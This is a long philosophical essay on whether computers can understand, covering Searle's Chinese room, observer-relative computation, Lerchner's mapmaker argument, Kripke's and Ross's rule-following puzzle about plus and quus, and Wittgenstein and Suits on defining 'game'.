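Another group of critics agreed that the room understands nothing, but blamed its isolation. They said that if the computer were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbols would be connected to real objects such as hamburgers. Searle replied that this gives up the idea that running a program is enough for understanding. He also said that he could be sitting inside the robot. The cameras would send him more Chinese symbols, and the symbols he sent back would move the robot's arms, but he wouldn't know this.

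The first point is correct, but it helps the bit-string argument very little, because a robot's computer still carries out a digital process. The second has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since it tells us only what the man would notice. What connects an inner state to hamburgers is a further question, which philosophers call the problem of grounding.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), about 67 percent of the philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards Searle's view that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and about 18 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that it does. On a separate question about which kinds of things are conscious, about 39 percent were willing to include some future AI systems, against 3 percent for the AI systems of the time. These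 answers are compatible, because someone can think that a future machine might have something that a man with a rule book lacks. Respondents weren't asked for reasons, and the survey took place two years before chatbots came into wide use.

### Whether syntax is in the machine

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer manipulates symbols. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he withdrew that assumption. He argued that a chip contains voltages, which count as 0s and 1s only because somebody treats them that way. He concluded that syntax, like meaning, is not a physical feature of the machine.

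His most famous example is the wall behind his back. It contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. If matching a program's structure is enough to run it, then the wall is running WordStar.

One way to exclude the wall is to require that different inputs would have produced different outputs. If a user of a real word processor had pressed a different key, a different letter would have appeared, but nothing similar is true of the wall. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini resist Searle's conclusion with causal, counterfactual or mechanistic accounts of this sort. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) also requires the match to hold across a range of inputs,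 so that nobody can read a program into a single recorded run. Searle accepted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought the deeper problem would remain, because somebody would still have to treat the physical states as symbols.

Bishop and Nasuto illustrate that problem with Spencer and colleagues' example of a logic gate, a small circuit that in this case has two inputs and one output. Its output is at 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and at 0 volts otherwise.

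| Inputs | Output | Reading with 5 V as 1 | Reading with 0 V as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The logical function AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Some logic gates output 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The same gate computes AND if 5 volts counts as 1, and OR if 0 volts counts as 1.

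In *The indeterminacy of computation* (2021), Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf conclude that a system's physical behaviour often leaves open which function it computes. This leads them to caution neuroscientists, who often explain what a group of neurons does by naming a function it supposedly computes.

Unlike some circuits, a full adder performs the same operation whether high or low stands for 1. It takes three one-bit inputs and gives their sum as a two-bit number. If two inputs are high and one is low, the first digit of the output is high and the second is low. With high as 1, this reads 1 + 1 + 0 = 10, which is binary for two. With low as 1, it reads 0 + 0 + 1 = 01, which is binary for one. Both sums are correct, as they are for every other combination of inputs. The circuit would still compute something else under other conventions, such as one that reads the outputs the opposite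 way from the inputs. Bishop and Nasuto accept that the number of consistent readings falls as a system becomes more complex, but they hold that some choice always remains.

This remaining choice may not matter much. Suppose the gate is wired into a car so that one input is at 5 volts when the driver's belt is on, the other is at 5 volts when the door is shut, and the engine can start only when the output is at 5 volts. If 5 volts counts as 1, the gate computes AND, and the engine can start if the belt is on and the door is shut. If 0 volts counts as 1, it computes OR, and the engine stays off if the belt is off or the door is open. These are two ways of stating the same fact. Once the wiring fixes what each voltage corresponds to, choosing between AND and OR doesn't change what the gate does in the car.

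Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical facts never determine a single computational description. Somebody has to decide where the system ends, which physical differences count and which states are inputs. They don't think evolution settles these questions for the brain either, since natural selection favours mechanisms that work and does not label their states. One of their examples is a chess program that an artist uses to control a strip of coloured lights. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it.

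That seems too strong. The artist has changed what the program is for, but it still follows the rules of chess, just as Haugeland's domino player is still in effect playing peg solitaire. If people disappeared, nobody would call the program's moves chess moves, but the machine would still treat some positions differently from others, as it does now.

If computation exists only relative to an observer, the same must be true of computation in brains. Michael Kirchhoff takes this view in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, where he accepts computer models of the brain as good science but doubts that neurons literally compute. This observer-relativity would undermine the bit-string argument, because "digital process" would no longer name a kind of thing that could be incapable of understanding. Searle recognized this in 1980, writing that if a digital computer is anything that fits some program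 under some description, then of course digital computers can think, because people fit many programs and people can think. He denied that anything understands solely because it runs the right program. His position therefore allows for a computer that understands for some further reason, which step 4 of the bit-string argument rules out.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) uses the claim about syntax to argue against computer consciousness. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he published the paper in March as his own view, not the company's. At least five response papers followed within months, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepMind Scientist's Paper Claims AI Can Simulate Consciousness but Never Actually Feel It*.

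He starts from a standard definition of what it means for a machine to compute. The machine goes from one physical state, p, to another, p′, while the program goes from one abstract state, A, to another, A′. A mapping f links the physical states to the abstract ones, so that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. For the logic gate, p could be two inputs at 5 volts and p′ an output at 5 volts. If f reads 5 volts as 1, then A is the pair 1, 1 and A′ is 1.

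Lerchner then argues that A is a concept, and that concepts exist only in a living being that has formed them from its own experience. The mapping f, he says, is an association in that being's mind. He calls such a being a mapmaker, and argues that without one there are voltages but no symbols, and therefore no computation.

Lerchner grants that a transistor settles at a high or low voltage whether or not anyone is watching, and he calls this discretization. But he argues that alphabetization, which means treating a whole range of voltages as one symbol, needs a mapmaker. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has decided that both voltages count as the same symbol.

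Engineers decide which voltages count as the same bit value when they design a chip. But once the chip is built, the next transistor responds to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way, and it would still do so if every engineer forgot why they designed it that way. Kanai and Ma call a computation intrinsic when the states it distinguishes make a difference to how the machine behaves. By that standard, at least some of the grouping of voltages is intrinsic to the machine.

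Lerchner infers from the need for a mapmaker that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. He therefore rejects other theorists' view that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. On his account, computation depends on consciousness and so cannot produce it.

This inference confuses a description with the thing it describes. Ryota Kanai, whom Bishop and Nasuto quote, replies, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." Calling a process a computation may require somebody with concepts, but the process itself could already have been running, and it could be part of what makes somebody conscious.

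The argument is about experience, so it applies to understanding only if understanding requires experience. Lerchner thinks it does. He says that to have the concept of red, someone must see many red things and pick out what those experiences have in common. In his view, a program that sorts pictures by colour has found a dense region in a space of numbers, but that region is not a concept without the experience of red.

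This is plausible for red, but much less so for the concepts in the bit-string argument. Cases of health or of addition share no look or feel. Adding three apples to two apples looks nothing like adding two columns of figures, but the result depends on the numbers in the same way. Lerchner says that people can combine concepts they already have, as when they imagine a flying red whale. But a flying red whale combines things people have seen, and it is hard to see how anyone could arrive at addition by doing that. Someone who thinks that having a concept means being able to use it will also say that Lerchner has settled the matter by definition. IBTimes UK reports a similar complaint from one published rebuttal, that the paper relies on a contestable theory of meaning.

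Lerchner responds to the objection that a robot's symbols get their meaning from its sensors and limbs. He agrees that a body solves the problem of reference by connecting the symbols with things outside the machine, and denies only that it produces experience. The sensors turn heat or light into numbers and the motors turn the program's results into movement, so the program itself only handles numbers. His agreement about reference matters more to a debate about understanding than his denial of experience, because Searle's complaint was that the symbols in the room are not about anything, and Lerchner allows that a robot's symbols can be.

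Another objection comes from Piccinini, who holds that a device can compute without its states representing anything, as long as its parts are organised to treat different states differently. Lerchner answers with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One person may read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock prices. This shows that the voltages have no fixed meaning. Piccinini can accept that, because on his account a device's states don't need to mean anything for it to compute.

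Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against Kanai's slogan. They agree that a mechanism exists whether or not anyone describes it. But they argue that "the right organisation" is an abstract type, since very different machines could have it, and that somebody has to decide which machines belong to it. This applies to any general term. Bacteria and whales both have a metabolism, although their bodies are very different, and nobody concludes that metabolism depends on an observer. Bishop and Nasuto themselves think that consciousness depends on metabolism. They say they identify only particular cases of consciousness with particular physical processes, but they need a general description as much as Kanai does to tell which processes qualify.

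They also discuss a reply from Ron Chrisley, who compares computation to a racing car. A McLaren alone is not enough to win a Grand Prix, because the team also needs a good driver and a good strategy, but a McLaren can still win, and the car still contributes. Similarly, computation could be one necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough for consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto answer that the physical processes would then fully account for the consciousness, and that calling some of them computation would add nothing. Even if they are right, this is a dispute about what explains the consciousness. A machine that met all the conditions would still be conscious, and it could still be a computer. Campero and colleagues make the same distinction between doubting that consciousness depends on computational organisation and holding that no digital system can be conscious.

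### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. Lerchner adds that a chip simulating photosynthesis makes no glucose. He distinguishes simulation, in which a machine manipulates symbols to track a process, from instantiation, in which it reproduces the process's physical workings. On this view, a program that gives the same answers as a person who understands only simulates understanding.

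A simulation of a calculation is itself a calculation, whereas a simulation of a storm produces no rain. If a phone app imitates an old pocket calculator and shows 56 for 7 × 8, its answer is as good as the calculator's. Similarly, somebody who loses to a simulated chess opponent has really lost. This is because people can do arithmetic with beads, gears or chips, while rain has to be made of water. The comparison with storms therefore works only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic, which is what the two sides disagree about.

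Searle and Lerchner can reply that the app calculates only for the person who reads the screen. Lerchner makes a similar point about clocks, whose gears tell the time only because someone has given their positions a meaning. But this reply applies equally to the old calculator, so either both it and the app calculate or neither does. It therefore makes no difference that the app is a simulation, and the question is again whether machines have syntax of their own.

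Kanai and Ma argue that calling a machine a simulation of a brain describes how people interpret its states. It doesn't tell us how the machine is organised, and the machine might have the relevant organisation as well. They conclude that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to name something it lacks. They claim only that if consciousness depends on how a system is organised, then any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain is also conscious. They do not claim that any present computer is conscious. It is also reasonable to ask anyone who denies that a simulated brain understands to name something it lacks.

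Bishop and Nasuto accept the demand and propose testing whether the machine is physically the same process as the original. A weather simulation consists of changing voltages rather than moving air and moisture, and no amount of added detail will turn it into a storm. The test works for storms but fails for addition, because an abacus and a calculator both add despite being physically quite different. It could still be the right test for understanding addition, if understanding depends on some physical process that computers lack.

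### Bishop on machines that understand nothing

J. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, has argued for years that it does. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) responds to researchers such as Judea Pearl, who traced AI systems' errors to their reliance on associations and wanted to teach them about causes. Bishop thinks this would change nothing important, because a machine that reasons about causes is still only computing, and computation can't understand anything. He calls the belief that it could a "category mistake", a term he takes from Ryle.

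He also remarked that decades of research had brought almost no progress in getting machines to apply what they know in one domain to another. That was reasonable in 2021 but is now dated, since a single model can write code, translate and prove theorems. His case against machine understanding rests instead on the Chinese room combined with other arguments, including his own "Dancing with Pixies" argument.

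That argument builds on Hilary Putnam's claim that any physical object can count as running any program for a limited time. For example, a program might pass through the states A, B and A. A rock is in slightly different physical states at one, two and three seconds past noon. If the first and third of these stand for A and the second for B, the rock has run the program. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, the rock would be conscious, and so would clouds, rivers and everything else. Bishop considers this absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough for consciousness.

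As with Searle's wall, the rock's states match the program's for only one run. If running a program requires the match to hold for other inputs too, the rock is not running it, and the conclusion about pixies does not follow. The argument therefore works against a very loose notion of computation, which few defenders of machine understanding need. Like Lerchner's argument, it is about consciousness, so it applies to understanding only with a further premise.

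Bishop and Nasuto think machines lack a stake in what happens to them. In their view, a living thing has such a stake because it must constantly rebuild its own parts to survive. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal will die if it doesn't eat, and nothing matters to a robot in this way. They don't think living cells alone are enough. Nasuto and colleagues once grew a network of rat neurons on a grid of electrodes and used it to steer a small robot. Bishop and Nasuto report that the robot showed no sign of understanding or agency, which they attribute to the lack of a whole living body. But they are judging the robot by its behaviour, which they don't accept as evidence in a machine's favour.

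The idea that understanding requires having something at stake has some appeal for health, but much less for addition. A being that could never fall ill might miss part of what people mean by "health", even if it could sort the healthy from the sick as well as any doctor. But a person adding up a stranger's shopping bill understands the sum just as well as if the bill were their own, despite having nothing to gain or lose from the total.

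## Whether a physical process can follow one definite abstract rule

Someone who adds up a shopping bill follows one rule, addition, even though other rules would have given the same total. Some philosophers think that nothing physical can follow one definite rule in this way. A similar doubt arose about the logic gate that computes either AND or OR, depending on which voltage counts as 1. Agreeing on what the voltages stand for settles which of the two the gate computes, but the doubt about following one definite rule remains even then. If understanding addition means following one definite rule, and no computer can do so, the bit-string argument has the extra premise it needs.

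### Plus and quus

The doubt about whether a physical process can follow one definite abstract rule comes from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Sanson's *Meaning and Rule-Following* quotes Kripke's definition of a function called quus. If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is x + y, and otherwise it is 5.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
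| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose an adding machine has only been given pairs of whole numbers below 57. Counting zero, there are 57 × 57 = 3,249 such pairs. Plus and quus give the same answer for all of them, so the machine's record fits both functions. Telling the two apart requires a pair with a larger number, such as 68 and 57.

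If the machine then answers 125, it is not computing quus, but it could still be computing a variant that gives 5 once either number reaches 69. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, suggests 3,998,702 as the limit and notes that a higher one is always available. A calculator that accepts numbers of up to eight digits has 10¹⁶ possible questions to answer. At a billion a second, it could answer them all in under four months, but a variant that gives 5 once either number reaches nine digits would still fit every answer.

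Kripke was mainly interested in people. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57. She answers 125, and is sure that this fits what she has always meant by "plus". A sceptic asks what makes that true. Her past answers fit quus equally well. She may remember thinking "I mean plus, not quus", but the sceptic can ask what she meant by those words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents this as a challenge to the idea that there are facts about what words mean and what thoughts are about. Kripke's "sceptical solution", which he attributes to Wittgenstein, concedes that there are no such facts. It holds that a person counts as meaning addition by "plus" if she uses the word in a way her community accepts.

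### Ross's argument

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, thought that people plainly do add, and used the puzzle to argue that they are not wholly physical:

- Some thinking has one definite form.
- No physical process has one definite form.
- So some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross calls a form definite if it excludes every incompatible form. Someone who squares 4 gets 16 by doing something that would work for any number. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that, barring mistakes, would have given 44 for 22 and 22. Similarly, modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is valid because it never leads from truths to a falsehood, and Ross argues that reasoning which only approximated this form would not be valid. He can't apply modus ponens to premises that are in Portuguese or too long to remember, but he thinks these limits don't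 affect what he is doing when he does apply it.

Ross relies on quus and similar examples to support the claim about physical processes. One is "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, all evidence that something is green is also evidence that it is grue. Another is that any finite set of points on a graph lies on many different curves. Ross also describes a function that equals x + y until y reaches 10⁴⁰ years and x + y + 1 from then on, so it first differs from addition beyond the expected life of the universe.

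Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether a machine adds. Ross goes further and argues that if nothing settles which of several incompatible functions the machine carries out, it carries out none of them. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he writes. He compares the machine to a flight simulator, which trains pilots although nobody in it is flying. In a later version of the paper, the chapter *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* in his book *Thought and World* (2008), he says that when Garry Kasparov played IBM's chess computer, only Kasparov was playing chess.

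### Whether people only simulate addition too

A materialist, who thinks that people are entirely physical, could accept that machines only simulate addition and add that people do the same. Pure addition would then be an ideal, like a perfect triangle, which nobody has ever drawn. Ross called the cost of this view "astronomical". Feser finds four objections to it in Ross's paper:

1. It is wildly implausible that nobody has ever added two numbers.
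2. Natural science depends on mathematics and logic, and it is hard to see how people could have built up either subject without ever really calculating or inferring.
3. If nobody ever reasons in a valid form, then nobody has a valid argument for anything, including this view.
4. To deny that people add, someone has to grasp exactly what addition is, and that is already a definite thought of the disputed kind.

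The first objection is partly about words. A reader commenting on the physicist Robert Oerter's blog post *What Does Ross Say?* (2013) pointed out that children learn sums from times tables and practice, and that if everyone agreed to call the result "simulated addition", people would carry on as before and soon drop "simulated".

The philosopher Peter Dillard answered the third objection in an exchange with Feser, saying that whether one sentence of a formal language follows from others doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Feser replied that the objection is about people's access to such facts. He said modus ponens might be valid even if nobody's thinking ever definitely followed it, but then nobody could claim to have reasoned validly.

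The fourth objection is the strongest, because anyone who denies that people add has to use the concept of addition. It counts against philosophers who hold that no thought is fully definite, a view Feser attributes to W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett. But a materialist can accept that people have definite thoughts about addition and hold that those thoughts are physical processes. The dispute is then about whether physical processes are as indefinite as Ross believed.

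### Looking inside the machine

In a footnote, Ross gives a four-line program that cubes a number, prints the result, adds one to the number and starts again. He says that whatever the machine has printed, it might have been doing something other than printing successive cubes. This doubt is reasonable for someone who has only the printout, but anyone who can also read the program has much more evidence about what the machine was doing.

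*More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013), another blog post, objects that Ross never considers how a calculator works. It treats addition with written numbers as rearranging digits by rule, and argues that gears and circuits can follow such rules in a definite way, whatever the digits mean to anyone.

An ordinary adding machine adds 68 and 57 one column at a time. It adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, giving a total of 125. Each column has the same mechanism, and no part of the machine compares the numbers with 57. A quus machine would need an extra part to make that comparison. An engineer can therefore open the case and work out what the machine would do with 68 and 57 before anyone enters them. Researchers have similarly worked out how small neural networks perform a form of addition.

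Philosophers use "dispositions" to mean what a person or machine would do in various circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems with using dispositions to explain meaning: finitude, systematic error and normativity.

The finitude problem is that dispositions cover only a finite number of cases. The eight-digit calculator can't give an answer for nine-digit numbers, and nobody could live long enough to add two numbers with 10⁴⁰ digits each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* make clear that the sceptic's point is that these further dispositions don't exist, not that we don't know what they are.

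This is true, but it applies to people too. Ross ignores the limits of human memory when he asks what a person is doing. If we also ignore the calculator's limits, and imagine it with more columns of the same kind, its method gives an answer to every sum. The sceptic can ask what counts as "the same kind", since some quus-like idea of sameness would also fit the existing columns. But the sceptic can also ask what counts as "the same way" when a person intends to go on in the same way.

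The problems of error and normativity are harder to answer. A man who regularly forgets to carry will give wrong sums, but he may still mean addition by "plus". His dispositions determine only the answer he will give, not the one he ought to give, which depends on what he means. Feser, following Kripke, applies this to machines. If a calculator gives 5 for 68 and 57, it may be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine. Feser argues that we can't tell which from its physical properties, because what counts as a fault depends on what the designer intended.

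This is the best argument on Ross's side, since a complete physical description of a machine covers what it will do but not what it should do. But it doesn't follow that the machine has no definite procedure. If a burnt-out wire makes the calculator give 5, that damage is also a physical fact, and an engineer who knows about it can predict the answer. The physical facts only leave open whether the change is a fault. To conclude that machines never add, Ross would have to show that adding requires a standard of correctness that comes from the machine itself.

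Brian Leftow has suggested that a brain and its surroundings together might determine what a thought is about, even if the brain alone does not. Feser replies that the same question about faults then arises for the larger system. He argues that even with a complete description of the physical universe, we could not tell whether someone's next answer is a sum or a mistake in computing quus.

### From what nobody can tell to what is not so

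Oerter's *Against Physicalism* (2013) accepts that we can never tell from a finite list of answers which function a machine computes, but objects that this shows only that we lack information. Many curves pass through a given set of points, and one of those curves may still have produced the points. Dillard had criticized Ross's argument in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), and according to Feser he made the same objection.

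Feser answers that Kripke and Ross explicitly rejected this reading. Kripke wrote that even an omniscient God could not establish whether someone meant plus or quus. Ross called the function indeterminate "physically and logically, not just epistemically".

But their examples may not support so strong a claim. Quus, grue and the curves all concern answers that nobody has seen yet, and Oerter is right about those. If the laws of nature leave nothing to chance, the machine's complete physical state fixes how it would answer any question it can take, however little of that state anyone has observed. But Feser may still be right about what the machine's states mean. In his 2017 post, he defines something as determinate if there is an objective fact about which of several possible meanings it has.

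Feser uses this definition to answer another of Dillard's examples. In mitosis, a cell's nucleus divides into two, each with an exact copy of the original chromosomes. Dillard imagines "schmitosis", which matches mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. All the cell divisions so far fit both descriptions, yet nobody infers that mitosis is non-physical. Feser replies that the cases are not parallel, because mitosis doesn't mean anything.

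This reply weakens the argument. If only meaning is indefinite, then a process without meaning can be definite, and a calculator may carry digits as definitely as a cell divides. Ross had claimed much more, including that a falling body fits some rival law as well as the usual one. Feser's version depends on the premise that physical states have no meaning of their own. Searle defends the same premise about symbols without mentioning quus.

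Dillard also argued that there are definite differences between logic gates, since an AND gate is not an OR gate. Feser again answers that what a gate computes depends on its designer's intentions. Another of Dillard's objections is that Ross followed Aristotle, and Aristotelians hold that a match naturally tends to produce flame, which looks like a definite physical fact.

Feser grants the tendency but denies that it is as definite as a concept. He borrows Hilary Putnam's example of a dog that is equally satisfied with fresh meat, canned meat, or vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes like meat. Feser infers that nothing in the dog's brain stands for meat in particular. This is plausible, but the reason may be that the dog can do so little with the distinction. We would have more reason to think an animal or a machine had a concept of meat if it could find out where its food came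 from and refuse the vegetable protein.

Dillard's last suggestion, which resembles Kripke's sceptical solution, is that people can count as adding, or as reasoning validly, as long as what they say doesn't get puzzled looks from others. Feser has a convincing reply. Beginners in logic are puzzled by the valid argument that either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue, that 2 + 2 is not 5, and that the sky is therefore blue. Many people nod along when someone infers from wet streets that it is raining, although the streets could be wet for other reasons. Puzzled looks also need interpreting, as words do.

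### Where the definiteness is supposed to come from

Oerter noticed that Feser and Ross disagree about calculators. Feser says that a pocket calculator really adds, because its designers and users intend it to. Ross says that it never adds. If Feser is right, a machine can follow a definite rule with help from people's intentions, and the remaining question is what makes those intentions definite.

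Feser answers that a concept is nothing but its meaning, unlike a word or a barber's pole, which also has a shape or colour, so it makes no sense to ask whether a concept might have meant something else. He argues that some signs must be like this, because if every sign had to be explained by other signs, as a dictionary explains words by other words, nobody would ever understand anything. Kripke called the appeal to such a basic state "desperate" because it leaves the nature of the state mysterious, but Feser thinks leaving it mysterious is better than accepting a contradiction.

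His argument shows that interpretation has to stop somewhere, but not that it stops at something non-physical. In §201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that this grasp shows in what people call following the rule and going against it. Reiland's overview covers several other answers to Kripke's sceptic, including appeals to simplicity and to experience.

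Philosophers are still discussing Ross's version of the puzzle. Ramos-Díaz (2024) lectured on what he calls the Kripke-Ross argument in *From Indeterminacy to Immateriality*. Mind Matters (2024) published a three-part conversation with Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher who has developed his own defence of the argument.

### Brains as well as computers

Oerter asked why Ross's reasoning should not apply to people. He imagined a woman, Hilda, who can add. Her physical behaviour fits quus as well as plus, so Ross's reasoning implies that she can't add, which contradicts his claim that people do. Feser replied that the contradiction arises only if Hilda is purely physical, which is the point in dispute. In his summary, machines don't do formal thinking, such as adding, because they are purely physical, and people can't be purely physical because they do think formally.

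Feser is right that the argument is consistent, but its distinction between people and machines does not depend on whether the machine is digital. Ross says the same of a mechanical adding machine as of a computer, and he denies that adding is a function among brain states. Feser holds that the brain is normally necessary for thought but not sufficient. He compares a thought to a written sentence, which can no longer convey its message if the ink is damaged, even though the message is not made of ink.

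So if the argument works, it supports the view that the intellect is non-physical, rather than the view that there is a limit specific to digital machines. Anyone who accepts it still needs a reason to think that no computer has a non-physical side.

Feser assumes that both sides agree on this, and most people would. One reader of his reply to Oerter disagreed, and thought that a machine with the right causal structure could have definite thoughts. The reader was drawn to panpsychism, the view that everything physical is conscious to some extent.

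Ross's argument also gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular task. He accepts that machines may do sums more reliably than people, and says that even a machine that beat every human at chess would not be playing chess. Therefore, no test of what a machine can do could count against his argument.

### Concepts with unclear borders

Adding, squaring and modus ponens are unusually exact, and Ross admits that it is harder to make a convincing case for other kinds of thinking. He argues that every thought has a general form, because somebody else could have had the same thought. Asserting something, for example, can't be halfway between two opposed forms, because then it would not be asserting.

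In his later chapter, Ross also argues that physical states leave the content of a judgement open, just as a musician transcribing an orchestral piece by ear could write several different scores that fit the sounds equally well. A smoke alarm and a motion alarm respond to different things, but he denies that the smoke alarm could judge that there is smoke in the room.

Ross also gives the example of two identical word processors. An American and a Spaniard each type "This is not a holiday", with different lists of public holidays in mind. The machines are in the same state, but the two people are making different judgements. So the state of a machine doesn't fix what somebody means by typing into it. But the example fits well with Leftow's suggestion that the surroundings help to fix content, and Ross calls it only an analogy.

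Feser offers a better example, the concepts of a triangle, which has three angles, and a trilateral, which has three sides. The concepts are different, but they apply to exactly the same figures, so a causal link to those figures can't by itself explain which concept a person has in mind. This counts against theories that explain a concept only by what causes people to apply it. A theory that also appeals to how people reason could distinguish the concepts, because someone may count a figure's sides without thinking about its angles.

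Vague thoughts are another difficulty for Ross. He considers the judgement that the French Revolution was a less profound social change than the Industrial Revolution. He says that without some standard of comparison, this judgement is too indefinite for any physical process to match. He is now claiming that physical states are too definite to be this thought, after arguing that they are too indefinite to be thoughts about addition. He also suggests that such a statement may not express a real judgement, which would exclude much ordinary thinking.

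The argument about vague thoughts assumes that a state must be as vague as what it represents. But a printer can print the word "tall" with sharp edges, and the word is still vague. Robert Pasnau calls this kind of mistake the content fallacy. A crude example is inferring that a thought about a red car is itself red. Feser defends Ross's main argument against this charge by saying that thoughts about addition are themselves definite, as well as being about something definite. That defence doesn't help here, because Ross gives no separate reason to think that the state behind a vague judgement must be vague.

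His original argument is also less persuasive for concepts with unclear boundaries, such as health and game. Two doctors may agree about every patient they have seen and then disagree about whether a man with slightly raised blood pressure is healthy. Perhaps nothing in either doctor's earlier thinking had settled the matter. Feser argues that it is self-defeating to deny that anyone definitely grasps addition, but one can consistently say that nobody's concept of health covers every possible case. If human understanding of health is itself indefinite, an indefinite physical process could still have that understanding.

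A defender of Ross could reply that even a vague concept is definitely one concept and not another, since someone thinking about health is not thinking about wealth. That is true, but a physical system can also respond to one thing and not another, as the smoke alarm does when it ignores movement. The alarm still doesn't understand what smoke is, and a more obvious reason than Ross's is that all it can do in response to smoke is sound an alarm.

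## What it takes to understand "health" and "game"

Another premise that could repair the bit-string argument is that no finite set of rules captures a concept such as health or game, so no program can contain it. To judge that premise, we need to know what people know when they understand such concepts, and whether they know it as rules.

### Wittgenstein on what games have in common

In §66 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein tells his readers to look at actual games instead of assuming they must share something. Many games have winners and losers, but patience has only one player, and nobody wins when a child throws a ball at a wall and catches it. Chess and tennis take very different kinds of skill. Ring-a-ring o' roses is fun, but has little else in common with either. He compares these likenesses to those in a family, where some members share a build and others a way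 of walking. He also compares them to the overlapping fibres that hold a thread together, although no single fibre runs its whole length.

Even if every game has at least one feature from some long list, Wittgenstein says it is playing with words to call this something all games have in common. A program could still use such a list, so family likeness alone does not show that rules can't capture the concept. His claim in §68 that the concept of a game has no boundary matters more here. He says it has none because nobody has ever drawn one, though anybody can draw one for a special purpose. If he is right, no list of features could be complete.

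He denies that this makes the concept defective. People could measure a field in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 cm. "Stand roughly there" is a usable instruction, although the logician Gottlob Frege held that an area with vague boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein also imagines someone who is asked to show the children a game and teaches them to gamble with dice. The person who asked can truthfully say that he didn't mean that sort of game, even if he had never thought of dice.

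According to §75 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, what a person knows about games is fully expressed in the explanations he could give. He can describe various games, show how to construct others by analogy, and say which things he would hardly count as games. Wittgenstein does not think the person also has an unspoken definition of "game".

### Suits's definition

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, offered a definition all the same, and defended it at length in his book *The Grasshopper* (1978). He listed conditions that are meant to hold whenever somebody plays a game and at no other time:

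1. The player tries to bring about a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
2. She uses only means that the rules permit.
3. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
4. She accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

In boxing, the state of affairs is an opponent who stays down for a count of ten. Shooting him would bring this about efficiently but wouldn't win the match. The fourth condition separates games from ordinary caution. Runners in a race keep off the infield because of a rule, whereas people crossing a minefield keep to the path because they want to live. Suits defines playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

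The definition handles some difficult cases well. Running for a bus is not a game, but Suits points out that someone who leaves home late on purpose to race the timetable has created one. In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell discusses an objection from the game scholar Jesper Juul. Juul suggested a race in which runners may cut across the infield, so that the rules don't forbid any efficient way of reaching the finish. Mitchell answers that this would be a shorter race with its own prohibitions, such as those against bicycles and bear traps.

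Other cases fit Suits's definition less well. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, thinks Suits refuted Wittgenstein, but admits that the definition includes mountain climbing, which people don't normally call a game, and excludes Ring-a-ring o' Roses, which people normally do call one. Suits himself said that games of pure chance only "almost conform", because they take no skill. He counted diving and figure skating as performances, not games, while Hurka (2015), in *On Judged Sports*, counts them as both.

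*A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position* adds the example of catch. A parent may tell a child to throw the ball back, but nobody appeals to a rule, and there is no way to cheat. A defender of Suits could say that the players follow unstated rules, such as throwing so that the other person can reach the ball. According to the paper, such rules are only descriptions made up afterwards. That seems right for a parent and a toddler, who would play the same way if nobody had ever formulated a rule.

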